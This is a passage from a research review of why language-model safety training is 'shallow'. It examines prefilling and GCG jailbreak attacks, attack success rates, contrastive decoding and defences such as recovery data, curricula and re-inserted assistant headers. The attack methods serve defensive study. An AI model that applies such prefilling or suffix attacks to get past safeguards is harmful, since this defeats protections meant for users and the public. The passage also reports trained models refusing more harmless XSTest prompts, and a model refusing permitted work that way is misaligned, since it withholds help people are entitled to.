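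The early peak may come from a general narrowing of the model's choices. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. They computed it by exponentiating the average entropy. At the start of a response, alignment can reduce the branching factor from about 12 to 1.2. A value of 1.2 could mean that one token has a probability of about 95% and another has the rest. If a base model divided its probability equally among 12 tokens and the aligned model put almost all of it on one of them, the other 11 would be base-favored.

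The branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, usually falls during a response in both base and aligned models. With fewer plausible tokens, fewer can lose a noticeable amount of probability, so a count over a shortlist could fall even if the training signal were equally strong everywhere. Yang and colleagues found this narrowing in tasks such as writing stories and news, so it isn't specific to safety. They also found that inserting unexpected text can make more tokens plausible again. A forced harmful opening is unexpected for an aligned model, so it might change the counts by itself.

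### Why the tokens become more frequent after corrective training

Bach and colleagues used base-favored tokens to design a training method that is supposed to complete the model's safety learning. If the tokens indicated incomplete learning, they should become rarer after this training. Bach and colleagues report in the preprint's appendix that the tokens became more frequent in all four models tested.

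They take this as evidence that the method works as designed, since it penalizes these tokens. That is a reasonable conclusion about the penalty. Lowering the probability of a token that is already less likely than under the base model makes it even more base-favored, and the freed probability has to go to other tokens. The fully trained model in the four-token example also has the highest count.

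But this explanation conflicts with the original interpretation. If more base-favored tokens can mean that training succeeded, a high count in an ordinary aligned model can't show that training stopped too early. Bach and colleagues would need an independent way to tell the two cases apart. The prefilling results can't do this for individual tokens, because they show whether a response became harmful, not whether the probability of a bracket or line break had reached its proper value.

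### The contrastive decoding experiment

A more informative experiment tests whether the difference between the models affects behavior. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes a response, contrastive decoding also runs the base model on the same context and lowers the logit of every base-favored token. The penalty for token $v$ is $\alpha(b_v - a_v)$, where $a_v$ is the aligned model's logit for that token, $b_v$ is the base model's, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength.

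Harmful outputs after a four-token opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little loss of general ability. Scores on eight of nine general benchmarks changed by no more than 1.2 points. The exception was ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hateful statements, where the score fell from 53.3 to 48.6. Bach and colleagues conclude that base-favored tokens are the actual mechanism behind the vulnerability.

Subtracting the penalty from the aligned model's logit gives

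$$a_v - \alpha(b_v - a_v) = a_v + \alpha(a_v - b_v) = (1+\alpha)\,a_v - \alpha\, b_v$$

The formula extends the change from the base model to the aligned model further in the same direction. If training lowered a token's logit from 3 to 1, setting $\alpha$ to 1 lowers it by another 2, to −1. Contrastive decoding does this only for base-favored tokens. Other tokens keep their logits and gain probability only because softmax redistributes what the penalized tokens lose. In the four-token example, with log probabilities as logits, the penalty raises the refusal token's probability from 0.70 to 0.79. Extending the change for all four tokens would raise it to 0.87.

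Enlarging the difference between the models greatly reduced harmful outputs, which suggests that the difference contains information about safety even after a harmful opening. If alignment training had taught the model nothing useful about such contexts, enlarging the difference should not have helped, unless it simply made the text incoherent. But the experiment doesn't show why the original difference was small.

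### Extrapolating from a fully trained model

Extrapolation can also make a model safer when training has fully reached its goal. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) combine the aligned and reference models' logits with weights $w$ and $1-w$. Setting $w = 1+\alpha$ gives the formula above, applied to all tokens. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) describes weights between 0 and 1 as interpolation between the two models and larger weights as extrapolation.

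At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the log-ratio between the two models is $r/\beta$ plus a constant. Multiplying it by $w$ gives $wr/\beta$, again plus a constant, which is the optimal log-ratio under a weaker KL penalty, $\beta/w$. This is exact for complete responses, but Liu and colleagues combine logits one token at a time, which only approximates it.

Suppose the reference model turns 10% of harmful openings into safe responses, and developers train with a harm weight of 2. A model that fully optimized this objective would still end harmfully 55% of the time. Extrapolating with $w = 2$ would be equivalent to a harm weight of 4 and would reduce the harmful share to 14%, while $w = 5$ would reduce it to less than 0.1%. A drop as large as the one in Bach and colleagues' experiment could therefore occur without any incomplete learning, if the KL penalty had been too strong. This is only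 an illustration, because real alignment training has several stages and no single penalty.

Liu and colleagues found a case of this kind in summarization. They trained a model with a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and tried weights of up to 10. Some weights above 1 gave better summaries than the original model, and models retrained with the corresponding weaker penalties performed similarly. They suspect the original penalty was too strong.

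Training that is not unfinished safety learning can also be extrapolated. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the same formula to find unwanted effects of training. Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. After training was complete, 1 in 10,000 of the model's answers to an unrelated question was harmful. Applying the formula with $\alpha$ at 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30.

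Extrapolation also works on unfinished runs. Goodfire followed a small OLMo 2 model through reinforcement learning that eventually made it comply with one harmful request in 1 of 100 samples. After 5% of the run, the model still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but with extrapolation it complied in 1 of 25. Since extrapolation works on both unfinished and complete runs, its success can't show how far training had progressed.

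### Questions the experiment leaves open

Strong extrapolation can damage the text. When Liu and colleagues used a weight of 10 on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, its answer to a harmful request began to lose coherence. An incoherent answer is unlikely to count as harmful, so incoherence could account for some of the apparent improvement in safety. Bach and colleagues give no value for $\alpha$ in their experiment, and most of their benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which reveal little about the quality of longer text.

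The divergence from the base model may indicate a problem. With the penalty, it is 10 at early positions, which means that the chosen tokens have a typical probability under the base model of at most $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000. For the late value of 6, the limit is about 1 in 400. The later words of a refusal are usually fairly predictable under a base model, so the late divergence should be much lower if the model wrote ordinary refusals. The text may have been strange, or Bach and colleagues may have measured the divergence on harmful text that the model didn't write. Human ratings of fluency would help settle this.

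The experiment also provides little evidence about late positions. The penalty applies from the fifth token on, after four fixed tokens. If it makes the model refuse at once, the model will probably continue the refusal without the penalty. Researchers could fix longer openings and switch the penalty on at different positions. To test whether base-favored tokens specifically matter, they could compare the method with extrapolation over all tokens and with penalties of the same size on randomly chosen tokens.

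### What a valid measure would need

A measure of unfinished learning needs a target distribution. Call the target at position $t$ $q_t$. The remaining distance is then $D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aligned}})$, and the share of the original distance that training has covered is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aligned}})}{D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})}$$

The partly trained model in the four-token example has covered 61% of the distance from the base model to the target. This share is negative for the model trained in the wrong direction. It is undefined when the base model already matches the target and unstable when the two nearly match, as they do for some late words of a refusal. The remaining distance is the better measure in those cases.

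The target also determines which tokens need more training. If the target probabilities had been 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 instead of all the probability being on refusal, the partly trained model would have lowered the second token too far and the third by the right amount, though both would still be base-favored.

In contexts that the fine-tuning data cover, the data provide the target. After a harmful opening, the optimum of the RLHF objective can serve as the target instead. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the largest possible gain in average reward is $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the optimal and base models, one in each direction. In the example with a harm weight of 2, that gain is 0.35, which is the increase in safe endings from 10% to 45%. The paper reports that PPO and GRPO fall short of the theoretical limit, while sampling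 many responses and keeping the best one comes close to it. The shortfall is evidence of incomplete optimization, but it is measured over whole responses and doesn't show at which positions it arises.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) defines a stricter target, the model's own distribution with all harmful responses removed and the rest rescaled. Suppose that after a harmful opening the base model continues with "First" 99% of the time and with a refusal word 1% of the time. If 2% of the responses that continue with "First" still end harmlessly, and all those with the refusal word do, the target probability of "First" is

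$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.02}{0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 1} \approx 0.66$$

"First" would be base-favored whether the aligned model lowered its probability too little, to 0.9, or too much, to 0.5. Calculating the target probabilities for a real model would require sampling many continuations from each context and judging whether they are harmful.

The measured effect of safety training also depends on the comparison model. In *ShallowDefend*, both the safety-trained model and its counterpart without that training differed sharply from the base model from the first token to the last, because both write an assessment before answering. Comparing the safety-trained model with the base model alone would have made this change in format look like an effect of safety training. Separating these effects in ordinary chat models would require a model with the same instruction training but no safety examples.

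If researchers had a target and a suitable comparison model, they could test the measure by continuing the original safety training. The model's predictions for tokens marked as unfinished should keep moving toward their targets, while its predictions for tokens marked as finished should stay the same.

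## What happens when the training is changed

The words that begin an ordinary refusal come early in the response, the base model predicts them badly, and they largely determine whether the response will be harmful. Ordinary safety data also never require a model to start refusing later in a response. All four explanations of shallow alignment therefore predict much the same KL profile for standard training. Their predictions differ when researchers change the data, the training schedule or the point at which the model either refuses or complies.

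| Explanation | Where the training signal is strong | Recovery data, same loss | New schedule, same data | Decision moved to a later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues: position | Early in the response | Little learning, and less the later the refusal begins | Late positions still lag behind | Divergence still declines from the first token |
| Lyu and colleagues: the base model's uncertainty | Where the model predicts the target token badly | Strong learning where the late refusal begins | Little learning at predictable late tokens | Divergence follows the badly predicted tokens |
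| Young: where harm is decided | Where the next token still changes expected harm | No direct prediction for fine-tuning | No direct prediction for DPO | Divergence peaks near the decision |
| Qi and colleagues: contexts in the data | In contexts that training contains | Strong learning in the added contexts, little elsewhere | Little change after harmful openings | No prediction |

These are strict versions of the accounts. Because of the shared parameters, a small effect where an account predicts none doesn't refute it.

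### Recovery data

Recovery data keep the ordinary SFT loss and change only the context. Let $h_{\le q}$ be the first $q$ tokens of a harmful answer and $r$ a refusal. Lyu and colleagues, who used the method as a baseline, write the loss on one example as

$$-\log\pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le q})$$

The harmful tokens appear only in the context, so the model isn't trained to write them. It is trained only to refuse after them, with the refusal starting at position $q+1$.

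Training on recovery data raised the divergence at late positions and often made Qi and colleagues' model more robust to attacks. Bach and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat to compare it with their own. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 23.0% to 0.8%. For GCG, an automated search for prompt suffixes that make a model comply, it fell from 51.0% to 1.6%, although the original rate varied widely between runs. The model also stayed safer after they fine-tuned it on harmless instructions, answering 4.4% of harmful prompts harmfully, compared with 21.4% for the original model.

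Autoregressive training alone therefore doesn't prevent deep alignment, and Bach and colleagues overstate their case when they write that it inevitably produces shallow alignment. Even if a model learns somewhat less from a late token than from an equally surprising early one, changing the training data is enough to compensate.

Recovery data also seem to contradict Young's conclusion that more data can't make alignment deeper, since they work without a change to the loss function. Young nevertheless counts their success as support for the theory. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "objective", because an objective is an average over contexts, and adding harmful openings changes that average. In practice, though, developers can add these openings without changing the training algorithm.

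### Harmful text at the start and in the middle

Lyu and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same 256 harmful instructions. One learned from ordinary refusals and another from refusals that came after 50 harmful tokens. For the third, they cut off a refusal partway, inserted 50 harmful tokens and trained the model to give the complete refusal from there. Half of every batch consisted of ordinary instructions with the original model's answers, to preserve its normal behavior.

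For the third version, they scored 32 insertion points for each example and trained on the one with the highest score. The score was the average log-probability of the next harmful tokens minus that of the most likely of four standard refusal openings. For example, if the harmful continuation averaged −0.5 per token and the most likely refusal averaged −3, the score would be 2.5. A high score means that the model is likely to continue harmfully and unlikely to refuse at that point, and that training on a refusal there produces a large gradient.

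The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model failed to refuse, by the number of harmful tokens in the test.

| Training | Place of the harmful text in the test | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | Start | 75.3 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary refusals | Middle of a refusal | 76.6 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Refusals after a harmful start | Start | 3.8 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 20.9 |
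| Refusals after a harmful start | Middle of a refusal | 18.4 | 22.3 | 27.6 | 34.3 |
| Refusals after a harmful middle | Start | 6.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 21.2 |
| Refusals after a harmful middle | Middle of a refusal | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 |

Further training on ordinary refusals is the closest thing here to a direct test of incomplete learning. If the original safety training had stopped too early, ten more passes over refusals should have helped, but the model still failed at least three quarters of the time. The test is imperfect because these refusals weren't the examples Meta used to align the model.

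The data-coverage hypothesis explains the results better, but its strict version is also wrong. Training the model to refuse after harmful openings also cut failures after harmful text in the middle of a refusal by more than 50 points at every length, even though the training included no examples of recovering there. It also included no examples of refusing after exactly 25 harmful tokens, yet the model did better at that length than at 50, which it was trained on. What the model learned carried over to new contexts, but training on those contexts directly would have worked better.

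The last two rows of the table are the hardest to reconcile with position decay. When the harmful text comes in the middle, the model has to start its new refusal later in the response than when the same amount comes at the start. If the model had learned less at late positions, the version trained on harmful middles should have failed more often with harmful text in the middle than at the start. With 100 harmful tokens, it failed 5.9% of the time in the middle and 21.2% at the start. Data coverage explains this result easily, since this version's training data had harmful text in the middle.

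These percentages measure refusal rather than harm. Lyu and colleagues counted a failure when the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A model that apologized and then resumed the harmful answer would have passed, and one that wrote nonsense would have failed. Two of the versions had also been trained to produce such phrases in this situation. Their rates therefore can't be compared directly with those from studies where a judge reads the response.

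The main pattern held for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Across both models, failures in the middle ranged from 13.2% to 35.3% after training on harmful openings and from 0.3% to 10.4% after training on harmful middles. However, Gemma failed more often at the start after training on harmful middles, up to 29.2% compared with 22.6%. The worst-case training also cut GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.5% to 2.5%, but Lyu and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original, so further refusal training of any kind might have contributed to the drop. They don't report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests.

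Like Qi and colleagues' KL result, these experiments don't distinguish data coverage from Lyu and colleagues' own explanation, the size of the prediction error, because a late refusal is both missing from ordinary data and very unlikely under the model. Researchers could separate the two by training on harmful openings after which the model already tends to refuse. This training should still help with other openings if coverage is what matters, but do very little if the size of the error is.

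### A new schedule for the same DPO pairs

Kumar and colleagues kept the DPO loss and the preference pairs, and changed the order of the pairs and the reference model. In May 2026 they proposed a curriculum that starts with easy pairs. To rate a pair, they have the untrained model answer the prompt and compare its answer $\hat y$ with the safe response $y^+$ and the unsafe response $y^-$, using embeddings $e$, which are numerical summaries of meaning:

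$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-})$$

If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the unsafe one, $m$ is 0.3 and the pair is easy. If the similarities are reversed, $m$ is −0.3 and the pair is hard.

Training then runs in three stages, each on a third of the pairs, from easiest to hardest. Within a stage, the number of available pairs grows with the square root of time, so the easiest half is available after a quarter of the steps. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the new reference.

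Kumar and colleagues measured how deep the effect went in 200 unsafe responses from their test data. At each position, they computed the suppression, which is the log-probability of the unsafe token before training minus its log-probability afterwards. Over positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. A typical token there became 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with the curriculum.

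Suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose by a factor of 2.7, which is a large change deep in the response. Total suppression over the first 128 positions roughly tripled, so the remaining positions, which include the first 19, gained slightly more proportionally, if anything. Suppression therefore seems to have grown by a similar factor throughout the response. Standard DPO had left room for further learning at all these positions, whereas Bach and colleagues expect the shortfall mainly at late ones.

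The updated reference model may explain much of the growth. When the current model becomes the reference, both log-ratios return to zero and the weight shared by all tokens returns to 0.5. In the earlier example, where the weight had saturated at 0.018, the update would make it 28 times larger. In Kumar and colleagues' plots, the gap between safe and unsafe responses does jump at the start of each new stage.

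The known optimum of the objective leads to the same expectation. If every stage reached it and taught the same reward $r$, three stages would give

$$\pi_3(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{3r/\beta}$$

This is the optimum of a single run with $\beta/3$. Three stages at $\beta = 0.1$ would then be equivalent to one run at about 0.033, and would change the log-odds between any two responses three times as much as a single stage does. The measured tripling fits this surprisingly well, given that each stage used different pairs and real training rarely reaches the optimum. The obvious control is a standard DPO run with the lower $\beta$, but all the reported runs used 0.1.

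Kumar and colleagues did separate the two parts of the curriculum in their attack tests. The table gives the success rate of attacks that prefill the response with 20 harmful tokens.

| Training | New reference each stage | Growing pool | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | no | no | 41.6 | 60.0 | 34.2 | 45.3 |
| Growing pool only | no | yes | 35.4 | 44.6 | 19.6 | 33.2 |
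| New references only | yes | no | 36.9 | 43.0 | 24.9 | 34.9 |
| Full curriculum | yes | yes | 29.1 | 23.5 | 15.3 | 22.6 |

On average, the growing pool reduced the success rate by 12 points, the new references by 10, and the two together by 23. So the reference model can't explain the whole gain in robustness. Kumar and colleagues didn't separate the two effects in the suppression results, and a smaller $\beta$ might deepen the profile without making the model equally robust.

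The data contained no examples of a response turning from harm to refusal, yet the curriculum halved the success rate of prefilling. This counts against the strict data-coverage hypothesis. A less strict version could still hold, because the rejected responses already put the model in harmful contexts. Suppressing a harmful response is weak evidence of recovery by itself, because the lost probability may go to another harmful wording. The prefilling test is better evidence because a judge model evaluated the complete response.

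Two things limit the comparison with ordinary safety training. The starting models were chat models that other developers had modified to remove refusals, and they may have retained some of their original safety training. The stronger training also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points, though refusals of harmless requests stayed close to zero.

### Targeted completion

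Bach and colleagues' own remedy, targeted completion, changes the loss. It combines a penalty on base-favored tokens with distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. The teacher's logits are

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\, z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\, z_{\text{base}}$$

This extends the change from the base to the aligned model by 20%, a mild form of the extrapolation in the contrastive decoding experiment. In the earlier example, the base model recovers from 10% of harmful openings, and a fully optimized model with a harm weight of 2 still ends harmfully 55% of the time. Extending the change by 20% would lower that to 45%. A student that only copied such a teacher would become somewhat safer.

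The penalty applies to the set $\mathcal{M}$ of 100 tokens whose logits fell most between the base and the aligned model:

$$L_{\text{completion}} = \lambda_{\text{reg}} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{M}} z_v^2$$

where $z_v$ is the student's logit for token $v$. Bach and colleagues describe this as suppressing base-favored tokens. But a squared penalty pulls every logit toward zero from either side, so it lowers positive logits and raises negative ones. Suppose a refusal word has a logit of 4 and two base-favored tokens have logits of 2 and −3. If the penalty moved both of these to zero, the first token's probability would fall from 12% to 1.8%, while the second's would rise from 0.08% to 1.8%.

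The model could also reduce the penalty without changing its behavior. If the 100 penalized logits were all close to 10, subtracting 10 from every logit in the vocabulary would remove almost the entire penalty and leave each probability unchanged. The distillation loss wouldn't prevent this, because it compares only probabilities.

Another factor is meant to strengthen the penalty where learning is less complete. It equals $1 + 2\,|\mathcal{B}_t|/|\mathcal{V}|$, where $|\mathcal{B}_t|$ is the number of base-favored tokens and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the vocabulary size. The detection algorithm always returns 100 tokens, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 the factor would be 1.0016 everywhere. It could vary only if the tokens were counted in some other way.

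Bach and colleagues used 330 harmful instruction–response pairs for the penalty and 5,000 math problems for distillation. They then tested the models on 384 harmful prompts from a different benchmark, and people rated the responses.

| Model | Prefilling success before | Prefilling success after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 84% |
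| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 48% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 83% |

These are substantial improvements, and no score on five general benchmarks changed by more than 1.2 points. None of those benchmarks measures whether the model refuses harmless requests. On Qwen-2.5 the attack still succeeded almost half the time, which suggests that learning was still incomplete.

Recovery data did about as well as targeted completion on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the only model on which Bach and colleagues compared the methods. Prefilling succeeded for 0.5% of prompts after targeted completion and 0.8% after recovery data, or two and three of the 384 prompts. Both rates were 4.4% after later fine-tuning on harmless instructions. The new loss and the detection of base-favored tokens therefore added almost nothing to what ordinary refusals in the right contexts achieved, at least on a model that was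 already fairly robust.

The results also do not show which part of the method works. Bach and colleagues never train with the penalty alone, with the teacher alone, or with a penalty on 100 random tokens. They give no KL profile after training, so there is no direct evidence that later positions changed more than early ones.

Qwen-3-8B's responses suggest another explanation for the improvement. Before the training, 9 of its responses to prefilled prompts were safe and included explicit reasoning about safety; afterwards, 196 were and did. In the published examples, the trained model breaks off after the harmful opening and starts to reason about how to respond. It may have returned to its usual habit of reasoning before it answers, and the math problems might have encouraged that.

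Bach and colleagues also used the method to repair models that had lost safety during fine-tuning. After the repair, prefilling succeeded in 44.5% of cases, compared with 69% to 73% for three existing methods and 47.4% for the model before fine-tuning. The repair therefore returned the model to about its original resistance to prefilling. This may not require the completion stage, since the procedure begins by distilling from the original model.

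### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes to change the objective more directly, by penalizing the model at every position where it fails to start a recovery. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", that may begin a turn to safety. The proposal adds this term to the RLHF objective:

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-\pi_\theta(\mathcal{R}\mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

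$Q$ supplies harmful text that the model would almost never write itself, $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma \le 1$ can weaken the penalty at later positions.

Beyond the harm horizon, the best next-token distribution has an exact form. If the base model starts a recovery with probability $p_0$, the best model does so with probability

$$p^* = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}\Big)$$

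where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the penalty simply adds $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of recovery. With $p_0 = 0.001$, $\mu = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, the best model recovers with a probability of about 96% at every position. With $\gamma = 0.95$, that falls to 4% at position 20 and 0.2% at position 50. Doubling $\mu$ would extend the protection by only about 14 tokens. A developer who wants deep alignment should therefore keep $\gamma$ very close to 1, at the cost of moving the model further from its base.

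Reaching this optimum could be slow because the penalty is linear in the recovery probability $p$. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds of recovery has size $p(1-p)$, compared with $1-p$ for the log-loss used to train on recovery data. When $p$ is 0.001, these sizes are about 0.001 and 0.999. Young's penalty would therefore train the model in the right contexts but teach it very little there until it had begun to recover on its own. Training on recovery data first, or using a logarithmic penalty, should solve this problem.

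Young presents no experiments, and some difficulties would show up only in practice. The word "I" can begin a refusal, but it can also occur inside a harmful answer. Young also notes that stopping a response partway may sometimes be worse than finishing it with proper context.

### Moving the decision

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) moves the decision ahead of the reply instead of adding recovery contexts. The model makes an assessment, writes COMPLY or REFUSE, and then replies. The developers trained it with reinforcement learning on conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges over several turns. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the final decision matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise.

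For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average share of safe responses on five benchmarks was 59.9% originally, 66.3% with instructions to use the new format and 90.4% after training. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 46.1%, 71.8% and 93.4%. But the trained models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

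Divergence peaks near where the decision would normally appear, which fits Young's account better than pure position decay. However, *ShallowDefend* computed this profile on replies by the original model, which contain no assessment or decision, so the peak is weaker support for Young than it seems. It is still evidence against a decline that begins at the first token. Computing the profile on responses in the new format would be a better test.

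The developers' interventions give stronger evidence that the decision matters. In 104 held-out conversations, they replaced the assessment and decision with fixed text and let the model write the reply. With a forced REFUSE, even the untrained models replied safely every time. With a forced COMPLY, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones, so training had also changed how the models reply after the decision. The trained models almost never output COMPLY on harmful requests, so they can have had little training in replying to such requests after it. Much of this protection therefore probably came through the shared parameters.

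Random sampling gives a rough idea of how much the decision token determines whether a reply is harmful. On direct harmful requests, the untrained Llama model occasionally switched from REFUSE to COMPLY. About two thirds of the replies after such a switch were harmful, compared with practically none after REFUSE. The outcome was therefore still uncertain after COMPLY, with a variance of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. The best possible model would use that remaining uncertainty to recover after a bad decision, so Young's theory doesn't imply that alignment should end at the decision token.

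Most of the protection is still close to the decision. The developers forced a REFUSE decision and then prefilled the beginning of a harmful reply. A few tokens of this text removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model stayed safe for longer, and its safety declined gradually as the harmful text grew, but the trained Qwen model gained little and eventually did no better than the untrained one. Both models were trained on their own responses, in which a harmful reply almost never follows a REFUSE. Qi and colleagues' data-coverage hypothesis predicts this weakness, and adding recovery examples after the decision would test the hypothesis directly.

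## Whether the model has not learned or does not act on what it knows

Training on recovery data for only 256 harmful instructions prevented most of the failures that Lyu and colleagues saw after harmful openings. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model which texts are harmful. More likely, the model could already recognize harm, and the training taught it to respond by refusing partway through a response. Under the incomplete learning explanation, something is missing at late positions, but it could be either the recognition of harm or the step from recognition to refusal.

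### Missing and unexpressed knowledge

Suppose a model's hidden state at some position contains a number $a$, which is 1 if the text so far is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Let $P$ be the probability that the model turns to a refusal there, with

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = w\,a - b$$

Here $b$ is the pull toward continuing the text, and $w$ is the strength of the link between recognizing harm and refusing. With $b = 6$ and $w = 2$, the model refuses 1.8% of the time after harmful text and 0.25% after harmless text. Raising $w$ to 10 increases the refusal rate after harmful text to 98% and leaves the rate after harmless text at 0.25%. The model recognizes harm equally well in both cases, but with $w = 2$ it rarely acts on that knowledge. If the knowledge were missing, the model's recognition of harm, $a$, would be the same for both kinds of text, and no value of $w$ could make it refuse more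 often after harmful text than after harmless text.

Researchers look for $a$ with a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. They can also intervene without retraining, for instance by inserting tokens into the context or by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states. The two views predict different results:

| Test late in a response | Knowledge missing | Knowledge unexpressed |
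|---|---|---|
| Probe | Can't separate harmful from harmless text | Separates them well |
| Asking the model whether its text is harmful | Unreliable answers | Mostly correct answers |
| Intervening with the weights unchanged | No refusals, or as many after harmless text | Refusals mainly after harmful text |

In most prefilling tests, the model must recognize the request as harmful, because it refuses the same request without the prefill. Attention gives positions late in the response access to the request, but the model may not use that information there.

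### Re-inserting the assistant header

Chat models mark the start of each response with a short fixed sequence of tokens, the assistant header. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted this header again partway through harmful responses. They tested Anthropic's proprietary Claude Sonnet 4 and nine open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, which ranged from 2 billion to about 120 billion parameters.

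The harmful text came from a GPT model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Each test prefilled a model's response with up to 2,500 tokens of this text and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, 25 prefilled tokens reduced the open models' refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

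To train a probe, Zhang and colleagues took 30,000 responses, a third of them harmful, and temporarily inserted the header after every 25 tokens, up to token 500. The probe used the hidden state at one token of the header. It classified new responses with more than 99.5% accuracy across model families and consistently did better than a probe at the last token of the response. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful and harmless cases overlapped when the header came directly after the prompt. As the response grew, they separated more clearly at the header but became harder to separate at the last token of the response. Inserting a line break instead gave a much weaker signal than any part of the header.

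The probe detected harm and stopped the response almost every time at all depths, but this doesn't show whether the model itself would refuse. To test that, Zhang and colleagues inserted the header and let the model write up to 20 tokens. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses that each method caught in Gemma-2-9B-it after 500 harmful tokens.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
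|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Training on recovery data | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Header inserted again | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Model asked whether its response was harmful | 99.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| Probe at the inserted header | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Inserting the header, with the weights unchanged, made a model that had almost never refused do so in roughly 80% to 95% of cases. The header triggered refusals on only 6.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so the model wasn't simply refusing everything. For Claude Sonnet 4, whose hidden states outsiders can't read, Zhang and colleagues added an assistant turn containing only the word "assistant". This raised its refusal rate, which had been between 0% and 15% after long prefills, to at least 90% at every prefill depth.

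How much refusal returns depends on the model. The next table shows the average success rates of four jailbreak methods on AdvBench, with checks every 25 tokens.

| Model | No defense | Header inserted again | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
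| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

In Ministral, the probe detected harm in 98% of cases, but the model refused after the inserted header in only 40%. The link between recognizing harm and refusing seems weak in this model even directly after a header, where safety training normally places refusals.

In the probing experiment, the harmful training responses and the harmful prefills came from the same fine-tuned GPT model, while the harmless responses came from public datasets. The probe might therefore have learned to identify the writer rather than harmful content. This would also explain why classification became easier as the response grew, since a longer text contains more clues about its author. The jailbreak results count against this explanation, because the tested models wrote that harmful text themselves. The probe flagged nearly all of it and seldom flagged the same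 models' answers to harmless questions. However, the unusual wording of the jailbreak prompts could still have helped the probe.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked several internal features of Gemma 2 that are associated with refusal. On one harmful example, these features were almost inactive throughout the response and then rose sharply at the inserted header. This pattern would be expected if the model had knowledge it was not acting on, but it comes from a single example, and the tool used to find the features had been trained on the base model.

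### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Earlier work largely treated recognizing harm and refusing as the same thing. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues subtracted a model's average hidden state on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from all hidden states largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But models mostly refuse the prompts they recognize as harmful and answer the rest, so the direction could have represented either recognition of harm or refusal.

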